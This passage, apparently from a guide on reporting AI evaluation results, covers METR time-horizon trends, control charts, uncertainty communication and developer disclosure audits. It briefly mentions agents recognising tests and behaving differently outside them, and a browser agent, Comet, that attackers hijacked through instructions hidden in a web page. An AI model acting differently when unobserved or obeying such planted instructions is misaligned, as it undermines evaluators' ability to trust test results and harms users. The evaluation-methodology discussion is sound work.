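| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 43 hours in a year at the slowest of these rates and to about 209 hours at the fastest. The shorter windows may capture a real acceleration, but they contain fewer models, so each model has more influence on the result. Even for the window since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days.

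The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A chart's author should therefore state the time window and the version of the test, and show at least one other reasonable window.

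The choice of models also affects the measured trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

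### Corrections to old points

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves of success against task length. The software had penalised steep curves, which tended to raise the 50% time horizons of the strongest models and lower those of the weakest, making growth look slightly faster than it was. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is about a month of progress. A reader comparing two recent models could easily notice the difference, but it hardly affects a trend over several years.

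METR keeps its current estimates on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has a dated log with an entry for the correction. A log like this lets readers find out why a number they copied in February no longer matches the chart.

METR also found that individual points near the top of the chart could depend heavily on which tasks were included. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is just very good at a few of them.

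Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too, so the ratios between models and the doubling time stay the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who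 attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### A control chart for the refund agent

More immediately, an engineer at the shop needs to know whether a drop in the pass rate from 87% last week to 84% this week means she should look for a fault.

A control chart helps with this decision. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s to monitor factory production. The shop draws a centre line at the usual pass rate p, and limits three standard errors above and below it. For n new tasks each week:

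limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 tasks and a usual pass rate of 87%, the standard error is 1.9 points and the limits are about 81% and 93%, so a result of 84% is well within them. Even if the agent never changed, its pass rate would fall by three points or more from one week to the next about 15% of the time. An engineer who investigated every such fall would search for a nonexistent fault about eight times a year.

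The limits produce a false alarm in only about three weeks out of 1,000, but they are slow to detect small declines. If the true pass rate dropped to 80%, the next result would have a 69% chance of falling below the lower limit. If it dropped to 84%, the shop would wait an average of about 11 weeks for such a result. A common extra rule, investigating after eight results in a row below the centre line, would cut that wait to about seven weeks and add few false alarms.

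The centre line also needs to be based on more than one test, because the shop's 87% could be several points off. About 20 weekly results from an unchanged agent would give a much better baseline.

### Limits for a fixed set of tasks

These limits are too wide if the shop reuses the same 300 tasks every week, because the luck of the draw no longer varies. The shop should instead estimate the limits from repeated runs of the same version. If the agent passes a share p of its K runs of a task, that task contributes:

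s² = p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1)

standard error = √(sum of s² over all tasks) / number of tasks

Suppose that in five runs of each task, the agent always passes 226 tasks, always fails 30, and passes the other 44 four times out of five. Its average is again 87%. The 256 tasks with consistent results add nothing to the variance, and each of the other 44 adds 0.16 × 5/4, or 0.2, for a total of 8.8. The standard error is the square root of that total, about three tasks or one percentage point, so the limits are about 84% and 90%.

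A fall from 261 passes to 252, or three percentage points, is now just outside the limits. The engineer should investigate, starting with the tasks that the agent used to pass every time. With the wider limits, she would have ignored the same result.

The five runs should take place on different days. If the shop makes them all in one afternoon, it will miss variation caused by a busy server or a slow database, and the limits will be too narrow.

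### Forty lines on one dashboard

False alarms multiply when the shop tracks many metrics. Suppose it has 40 independent metrics and tests each for a change at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

On average there will be two false alarms a week. Limits of three standard errors reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 10% a week, which still means five or six a year.

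Metrics from the same runs are usually not independent. For example, a database fault could lower the pass rate, pass^5 and several topic scores at once. A week without any false alarm is therefore more likely than the formula implies, but false alarms then occur in groups, which can look like convincing evidence of a real change.

The shop could divide the 5% by 40 and test each metric at 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm would then be at most 5%, but a metric would have to move by about 3.2 standard errors to count, so the shop would miss more real changes. The shop could instead repeat the test whenever a metric triggers an alarm. The chance that at least one of the 40 gives a false alarm twice in the same direction is about 5%. This works only if the second test uses new runs.

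The shop should choose in advance a few metrics that can stop a release, and treat the rest as hints about where to look. It shouldn't wait for statistical significance before reading the transcript of a severe violation.

A developer with 40 unchanged metrics has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to have made a statistically significant improvement. Publishing a chart of that metric alone would mislead readers, even though the chart would be accurate.

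### Axes

The shop's pass rate rose from 83% to 87%. If a bar chart's axis starts at 80%, the second bar is more than twice as tall as the first. In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (2021), Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues tested such truncated axes in five studies. They found that 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it, and PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible too.

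Bars should start at zero. The advice for line charts is less clear, because a fall from 87% to 80% is hard to see on an axis from 0% to 100%. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) found that truncation also exaggerated differences in other kinds of chart, even when the design drew attention to it. The paper advises designers to choose the scale based on which differences are meaningful. For the shop, an axis from 75% to 100% with the control limits drawn in would let readers compare each movement with ordinary variation.

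On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. This suits METR's data, in which the time horizon is 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On a linear axis, GPT-4 would be barely above zero. But a logarithmic axis makes large uncertainties look small. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes but takes up only a fifth of the height of a logarithmic chart from 1 to 1,000 minutes.

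Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range without an unusual gain in ability.

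### Smoothing and missing weeks

A moving average makes a noisy line easier to read, but it is slower to show a drop. Suppose the agent's pass rate drops from 87% to 79% in one week and stays there. With new tasks each week, the first result of 79% is below the lower limit of 81%. A four-week average shows 85%, then 83%, 81% and 79%, so a sudden drop looks like a gradual decline. The engineer might then look for a slow change in customers instead of the update that caused the fault.

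Consecutive four-week averages also share three of their four results, so random variation can look like a trend. The shop can avoid most of these problems by showing every weekly result as a dot and the average as a faint line behind the dots.

If a week has no test result, the line should have a gap. Joining the points on either side suggests that the agent performed normally in between, but the test may have failed because the agent kept crashing. A short note giving the reason would let readers judge what the gap means. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test every release. An August 2026 copy of the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

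### Best results and ceilings

Many charts show only the best result so far. The line on such a chart can never fall, and luck alone can raise it. If the shop tested an unchanged agent with a true rate of 87% on 300 new tasks every week, the best result so far would average about 90% after ten weeks and 91% after a year. Charts of record-setting models are useful for tracking what the most advanced AI can do, but a buyer of a cheaper model also needs to see results for models that set no record.

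As scores approach 100%, the line flattens even if agents keep improving. An agent that goes from 99% to 99.5% has halved its failures, but on 300 tasks this is a change from three failures to one or two, which could easily be chance. A chart of failures would make the improvement easier to see, but only a larger or harder test would show whether it was real.

METR has reached such a ceiling. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated, and it warns on its web page that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A flat line near the top of METR's chart would therefore be weak evidence that progress had slowed.

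### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, after critics accused it and its competitors of neglecting safety. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* notes that companies had been publishing safety reports months late or not at all. OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, whereas system cards describe a model at its launch.

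OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) let readers compare models on four kinds of test: whether a model produced forbidden content or refused harmless requests, whether it withstood jailbreaks, how often it got facts wrong, and whether it followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. OpenAI described the results as a snapshot covering only a subset of its safety tests, so a line on the hub could stay steady while scores on an unpublished test fell.

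The tests soon changed. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that its standard test for forbidden content was saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. According to an independent tutorial called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, by February 2026 the hub had added newer tests with longer conversations and was using a "verified" variant of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The original page had listed SimpleQA without that label. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from 2025 and 2026 would have to check which variant each one came from.

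OpenAI handled a change of test sets well in October 2025. It ran both the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on the new sets, so readers could compare the two. It reported that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all of the roughly 4,000 questions, this rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

OpenAI still listed the hub among its safety work in October 2025. By August 2026, its safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' web pages. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the original hub has closed. The newer site, *Deployment safety*, lists system cards and dated updates, including one from 29 October 2026 for the model GPT-6 Luna. Its front page has no chart, so readers who want a trend must collect the numbers from separate cards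 and check that the tests match.

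## How readers understand stated uncertainty

Readers may misunderstand an interval even when testers have calculated and drawn it correctly. The experiments below studied how people read error bars, probability words and admissions of doubt in scientific results, climate forecasts and official statistics. None of them used AI reports, so applying their findings to the refund shop's readers takes some judgement.

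### Error bars

*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), by Belia and colleagues, tested 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine online. Participants adjusted a figure until the difference between two averages with error bars seemed just large enough to be statistically significant. Many had severe misconceptions. They did not properly distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard-error bars, which are about half as long, or understand why it matters whether the two averages are independent.

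When the difference between two independent averages with equal margins of error is just significant, their 95% intervals can overlap by about 29% of their length, whereas standard-error bars would have a gap between them. If both averages come from the same tasks, as with the shop's two versions, overlap doesn't show whether the difference is significant, because that depends on how many individual results changed. The shop should therefore plot the difference with its own interval.

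Readers also need to know what error bars represent. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles in *Nature Methods* from 2012. Of the error bars in those articles, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation.

Solid bars can also mislead readers. Newman and Scholl showed in 2012 that people judge a value inside a bar to be more likely than one the same distance above its top. If the shop drew a bar up to 87%, a true rate of 85% would seem more plausible than one of 89%. *The Paradox of Certainty*, a conference abstract, reports that many viewers mistook the middle of a bar for the average. Viewers estimated averages more accurately from dots, although dots may make the data seem less variable than they are. A dot with a line through it and a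 caption explaining the line would avoid most of these errors.

### Averages and single cases

A reader can know what a confidence interval is and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Hofman and colleagues asked 2,351 people to imagine a boulder-sliding competition on ice. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

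Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the averages. These were only about two metres long, because they came from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover the range of single slides and were about 60 metres long. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check, leaving 1,743 participants.

| What participants saw | Average estimate of the chance of winning | Average price they would pay for the special boulder |
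|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars, for someone indifferent to risk |

Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the price gap to 72 versus 54. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues found that showing the confidence intervals on a longer axis helped a little. An animation of randomly chosen slides worked about as well as prediction intervals.

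The shop could mislead its readers in the same way. Suppose the agent takes 60 seconds per request on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds over 300 first runs. The confidence interval for the average is 58 to 62 seconds, but a customer could easily wait 25 seconds or 95. A manager planning computing costs for thousands of requests needs the average, while the designer of the waiting screen needs the range of individual waits.

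The same applies to failures. The shop's interval of 83% to 90% implies a long-run average of 29 to 52 failures per 300 requests. The number in the next 300 will also vary by chance, so the manager should have enough staff to handle about 23 to 55.

### Words for probability

Many authors would rather write "unlikely" than give a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines such words in a table, where "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and gave the lowest and highest values they considered plausible.

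The researchers counted an answer as consistent only if the volunteer's whole range fell within the panel's definition. For "very likely", 3% of the volunteers without the table and 6% of those who could open it with a click met this standard. The strictness of the standard doesn't explain the whole result, because about half of the volunteers in both groups gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. Some of the sentences contained confusing double negatives, though Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

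A larger study, with almost 11,000 responses across 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. In every sample, people took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the number appeared next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, this doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

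Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. When Budescu and his colleagues set new ranges using American data and tested them on British and Australian answers, consistency rose from 26% to around 40%. Some of this gain may reflect wider ranges for the extreme terms, and most answers still fell outside the new ranges.

Organisations also define the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that US intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66% to 100% for the IPCC but 60% to 90% for NATO. Experts in the same field do not always agree either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was avalanches.

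"Severe violations are rare" is a poor sentence for the shop's report. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of studies, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. For a shop with 10,000 requests a day, that would be 1,000 severe violations daily. The shop can keep the word, but it should give the number in the same sentence.

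### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may worry that readers will trust a report less if it states uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people that tested this. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

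On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop for the sentence was statistically significant. Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled four of the experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
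|---|---|---|
| Estimate with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, not significant |
| Sentence without a number | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. The word "estimated" alone had no significant effect on perceived certainty or trust. In two of the earlier experiments, adding "estimated" or "around" also did not make a number seem less certain. If a developer writes "an estimated 87%", most readers probably won't understand that the figure is uncertain.

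In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a statement of uncertainty without a range could lower trust in both. However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

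Most of these texts were about official or scientific figures. A company that reports on its own product has more to gain from a good number, and readers may react differently when it states uncertainty. Some loss of trust can also be appropriate. If a company tested its system on only 20 tasks, a buyer should trust the pass rate less after seeing the uncertainty interval.

However, buyers may not notice how wide an interval is. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and participants did not see the number as significantly more or less certain, perhaps because they could not tell whether the range was wide for an unemployment figure. The shop should therefore explain what the interval means for the decision, for example "83% to 90%, so the true rate could be above or below our 85% bar".

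### Three statements about safety

Reports often confuse three statements that need increasing amounts of evidence. The trial conditions in the last row are invented.

| Short form | What it is about | Correct wording for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| "No violation was found" | The result of one search | "In 1,500 test runs, the automated judge flagged 45 for violations, none of them severe. We don't know how many severe violations it misses." |
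| "The rate is below x" | How common violations could be in similar requests | "If the judge misses none, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar requests lead to a severe violation." |
| "The system is safe" | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use | "We accept the risk for a three-month trial in which staff approve every payment. We have not tested the agent on fraud." |

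The short form in the first row would be false for the shop, because the judge flagged 45 runs for milder violations. "No severe violation occurred" would also be too strong, because the judge may have missed one.

To get from the first statement to the second, the shop has to make assumptions about the judge, the choice of tasks and how closely repeated runs agree. The 1% limit is the cautious one because it treats the five runs of a task as one observation. Some readers will take "below 1%" as a forecast that the rate will be nearly 1%. The shop can prevent this by writing "We found none, but the test was too small to rule out a rate of up to 1%."

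No test result alone supports the third statement, because the shop also has to decide which harms matter, how much risk is tolerable and who will catch mistakes. The report should therefore name the person who accepted the risk and list their conditions.

Comparisons lead to a similar mistake. If the new version gained 40 tasks and lost 28, the interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.4 points. The improvement is not statistically significant, but the new version could still be much better, so it would be wrong to write that the versions perform equally well. Correct wording would be "The new version passed 4 points more, but the true difference could be anything from about 1 point worse to 9 points better."

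The shop can sometimes make a stronger claim if it sets a tolerance in advance. Suppose it decided before the test to accept a version that was up to 2 points worse but cheaper to run. The whole interval is above −2, so the shop can report that the new version meets this condition. If it chose the 2 points after seeing the interval, the claim would be much weaker.

### Choosing a format

The format of a result should depend on the decision the reader has to make. All the entries below describe the same test of the new version. The dot plot assumes 13 gains and one loss.

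| Format | The shop's result | Decision it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 87% | Narrowing a long list of agents | Looks more exact than it is |
| Interval | 87% (83% to 90%) | Whether the agent meets a minimum pass rate | Readers may take it for the range of single outcomes |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 similar requests, the agent would get about 13 wrong, or between 10 and 17" | How many staff to keep for corrections | Readers may expect exactly 13 in every 100 |
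| Dot plot | 300 dots, with the 13 gains and the loss in different colours | Whether to ship an update, and which tasks to inspect | A severe failure looks like any other dot |
| Sentence | "Passes most requests from honest customers; untested on fraud" | Whether to allow a particular use | "Most" could mean 55% or 95% |

Frequencies are particularly useful when a reader has to combine several rates. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better judgements with wording such as "1 out of 10" than with "10%", including when judging health risks and reasoning from evidence to causes.

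The shop's judge poses a problem of this kind. Few readers could work out from its error rates how many of its flags are correct, but "about 15 of the 45 flagged runs contained a violation" is easy to understand.

A sentence and an interval work well together because the sentence gives the scope of the test, which no interval can express, and the interval keeps readers from having to guess what "most" means. For a regulator concerned with severe harm, the shop should report the upper limit on severe violations, and the number of tasks it is based on, instead of the pass rate.

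### Two views of one record

Evaluation Cards presents conflicting scores differently to researchers and policy staff. If a model's scores differ between test setups, the research view gives the size of the difference, such as 0.07, and lists the settings that varied. The summary view for policy staff gives a plain-language caveat. It also reduces the metric details to one line, such as "Higher scores rank higher", and has fixed entries for what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

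One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed called the time saved "huge", but a reader can save time and still misunderstand the result. The researchers plan to test usability systematically.

The experiments above suggest two improvements that such tests could examine. A caveat without a number may lower trust without showing how serious the problem is, so the summary view could keep the figure: "Scores for this model differ by 7 points depending on how testers set it up." The summary should also include any detail that could reverse a decision. Readers have to switch to the research view for more detail, and in Budescu's 2009 experiment, a table that was a click away helped volunteers very little.

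### Doubts without a number

Some doubts are hard to express as a number. The shop's staff wrote the test conversations and a language model played the customers, so the agent may do worse with real people, but nobody knows by how much. Kerr and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty because it concerns the quality of the evidence behind a figure. A confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty, which is about the figure itself.

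The shop can state indirect uncertainty as a level of confidence with reasons. It first has to define the levels, or "medium" will be as vague as "likely". It could use "high" if results from live requests agree with the test, "medium" if staff have compared the test with live requests and found them similar, and "low" if nobody has checked. The statement for the pass rate might then read:

"We have low confidence that the 87% applies to live customers. A language model played the customers, and it gave complete order details more often than we think real people do. The live rate is therefore more likely to be lower than higher. We will review 200 randomly chosen live refunds in July and revise this statement."

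This gives the reader the direction of the likely error and the date when better evidence is expected. It also keeps confidence separate from probability. "Low confidence in a pass rate of 87%" means that the evidence for that rate is weak, not that the agent has a low probability of passing.

Evaluation awareness needs similar treatment. If staff read 100 transcripts and found no sign that the agent had recognised the test, the shop could write: "We have low confidence that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. We found no mention of testing in 100 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it." If the report gave only the finding from the transcripts, readers might think the shop had ruled out evaluation awareness.

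People who know the system can sometimes give a rough range. For example, two staff members who handle live refunds might put the live pass rate between 70% and 88%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), recommends a scale for expert judgements that pairs each term with a range of probabilities. The shop should label its range as a judgement, name the people who made it and report it separately from the interval calculated from the runs. If staff can't agree on a range, it is better to give the level and the reasons than to invent one.

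Statements of this kind could still make readers trust the shop a little less, since readers in the experiments reacted worst to uncertainty stated without numbers. But the sentences in those experiments were vague and gave no reasons. It would be worth testing whether readers react better when a report explains the doubt and what the tester will do about it.

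## What developers publish and who checks it

Even a well-worded statement of uncertainty helps readers only if the developer publishes the result and enough detail to check it. Researchers have counted how often this happens across public benchmark results, agents and companies.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards software to audit about 102,000 public results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

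Developers' own results had the largest gaps. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. But a setting may be missing from the database because the developer kept it private, or because nobody copied it from an appendix.

The median benchmark had three of 28 fields filled in, or 10.7%, which reflects gaps in the database more than gaps in the benchmarks' own documentation. Many of the fields come from a separate card that describes the benchmark, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the others 11%. A benchmark without a card could therefore count as almost undocumented even if a research paper described it thoroughly.

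For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to compare with the first. That party is often an outsider rather than the developer. For example, third parties reported 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5. The share of benchmarks with results only from the developer was highest for agent tests, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety tests.

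Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party, and only 7.2% of them showed a difference above the threshold, but most of the others probably had no metric in common and could not be compared. The 51.9% figure therefore does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

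Chance explains some of the differences in scores, but less when the test is large. If two testers each draw a separate set of 1,000 questions for a model that gets 85% right, their scores will differ by five points or more only about 0.2% of the time. Scores from organisations that use the same fixed questions should differ even less by chance. Different settings and mistakes in matching model and benchmark names are more likely causes. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

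The audit covers only results that somebody added to the repository, and it over-represents English-language tests and the most advanced models. It is good evidence that a buyer who relies on public databases can check very little, but weaker evidence about what developers have published elsewhere.

### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count for agents. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and corrections from developers. Eight of its fields concern safety, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

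| Type of agent | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|
| Tools for building business agents (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents that operate a browser or device (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they reviewed. They found third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found published capability scores for nine agents, often without safety results.

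Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A separate card matters because most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model made by another company, and the model's system card can't show what happens when a different company adds tools, memory and permission to act. Perplexity's browser agent Comet, for example, works with very little supervision once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, although security researchers had shown that attackers could take control of it with instructions hidden in a web page.

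Business tools often come with a different kind of evidence. HubSpot's agent builder had security certificates and had undergone a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but HubSpot had published neither the test's method nor its results. If the refund shop built its agent with such a tool, it would have to test for itself whether the agent pays the wrong customers, because a data security certificate does not cover that.

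A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Chinese.

### What model developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on one flagship model each from around mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. On the evaluation indicators, far fewer companies published what others need to check their scores than published the scores themselves.

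| What the company disclosed | Companies | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results at release | 12 of 13 | All but Midjourney |
| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 2 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | None |
| Risk results at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 1 | IBM |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
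| How well the safeguards work | 3 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |

Google and Meta are missing from the row on risk results. The indicator requires results at the time of release, so a report that appears weeks later does not count. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, whereas risk results could help someone sue.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the drop is a poor measure of how much companies changed. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several stricter. Participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Taking part raises scores, since a company can publish missing information when the researchers ask for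 it.

Some disclosures also stopped. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

System cards have since become longer, and more companies publish them. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards collected in September 2026. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and the card for Astra was the longest of OpenAI's. Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card.

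Length has not made the cards easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist mainly of capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests, behaviour or the decision to release. The number of measured results ranges from a handful to dozens. Two developers may publish long tables with few tests in common, and even when they run the same test, they may use different tools, tasks or amounts of reasoning. A buyer assessing which of two models is safer may therefore read for four hours and find hardly any comparable numbers.

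### Choosing which results to publish

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because developers choose which results to include. They often test many versions of a model before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. A company that can do this may publish only the best score.

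Suppose a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is about what the refund shop gets from 300 tasks. Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky, and the developer publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then on average:

overestimate = standard error × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

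For ten draws the expected maximum is 1.54, so the published score is about 3.1 points too high.

| Variants tested | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

The overestimate can also be much larger than average. With ten variants, the best score has about a 21% chance of being at least 4 points too high. A 95% confidence interval around the published score does not account for this, because the usual formula assumes the developer tested only one variant.

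Choosing the best variant is still sensible if the variants differ. Suppose their true pass rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer of ten will then score about 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that lead reflects a higher true pass rate, so the developer releases a better model than it would by choosing at random, but the published score is about 2.2 points too high.

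When a developer tests ten variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, the bias is smaller if all ten attempt the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises every score and gives no variant an advantage. The simplest correction is to retest the highest-scoring variant on new tasks and publish only the second score. If that is too expensive, the developer should at least report how many variants it tested.

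Leaving out whole tests has a similar effect. If a model has the same true score on ten tests, each with a standard error of 2 points, the average of its five best results will be about 1.5 points too high. Most models are better at some things than others, so the omitted tests are also likely to cover a model's true weaknesses.

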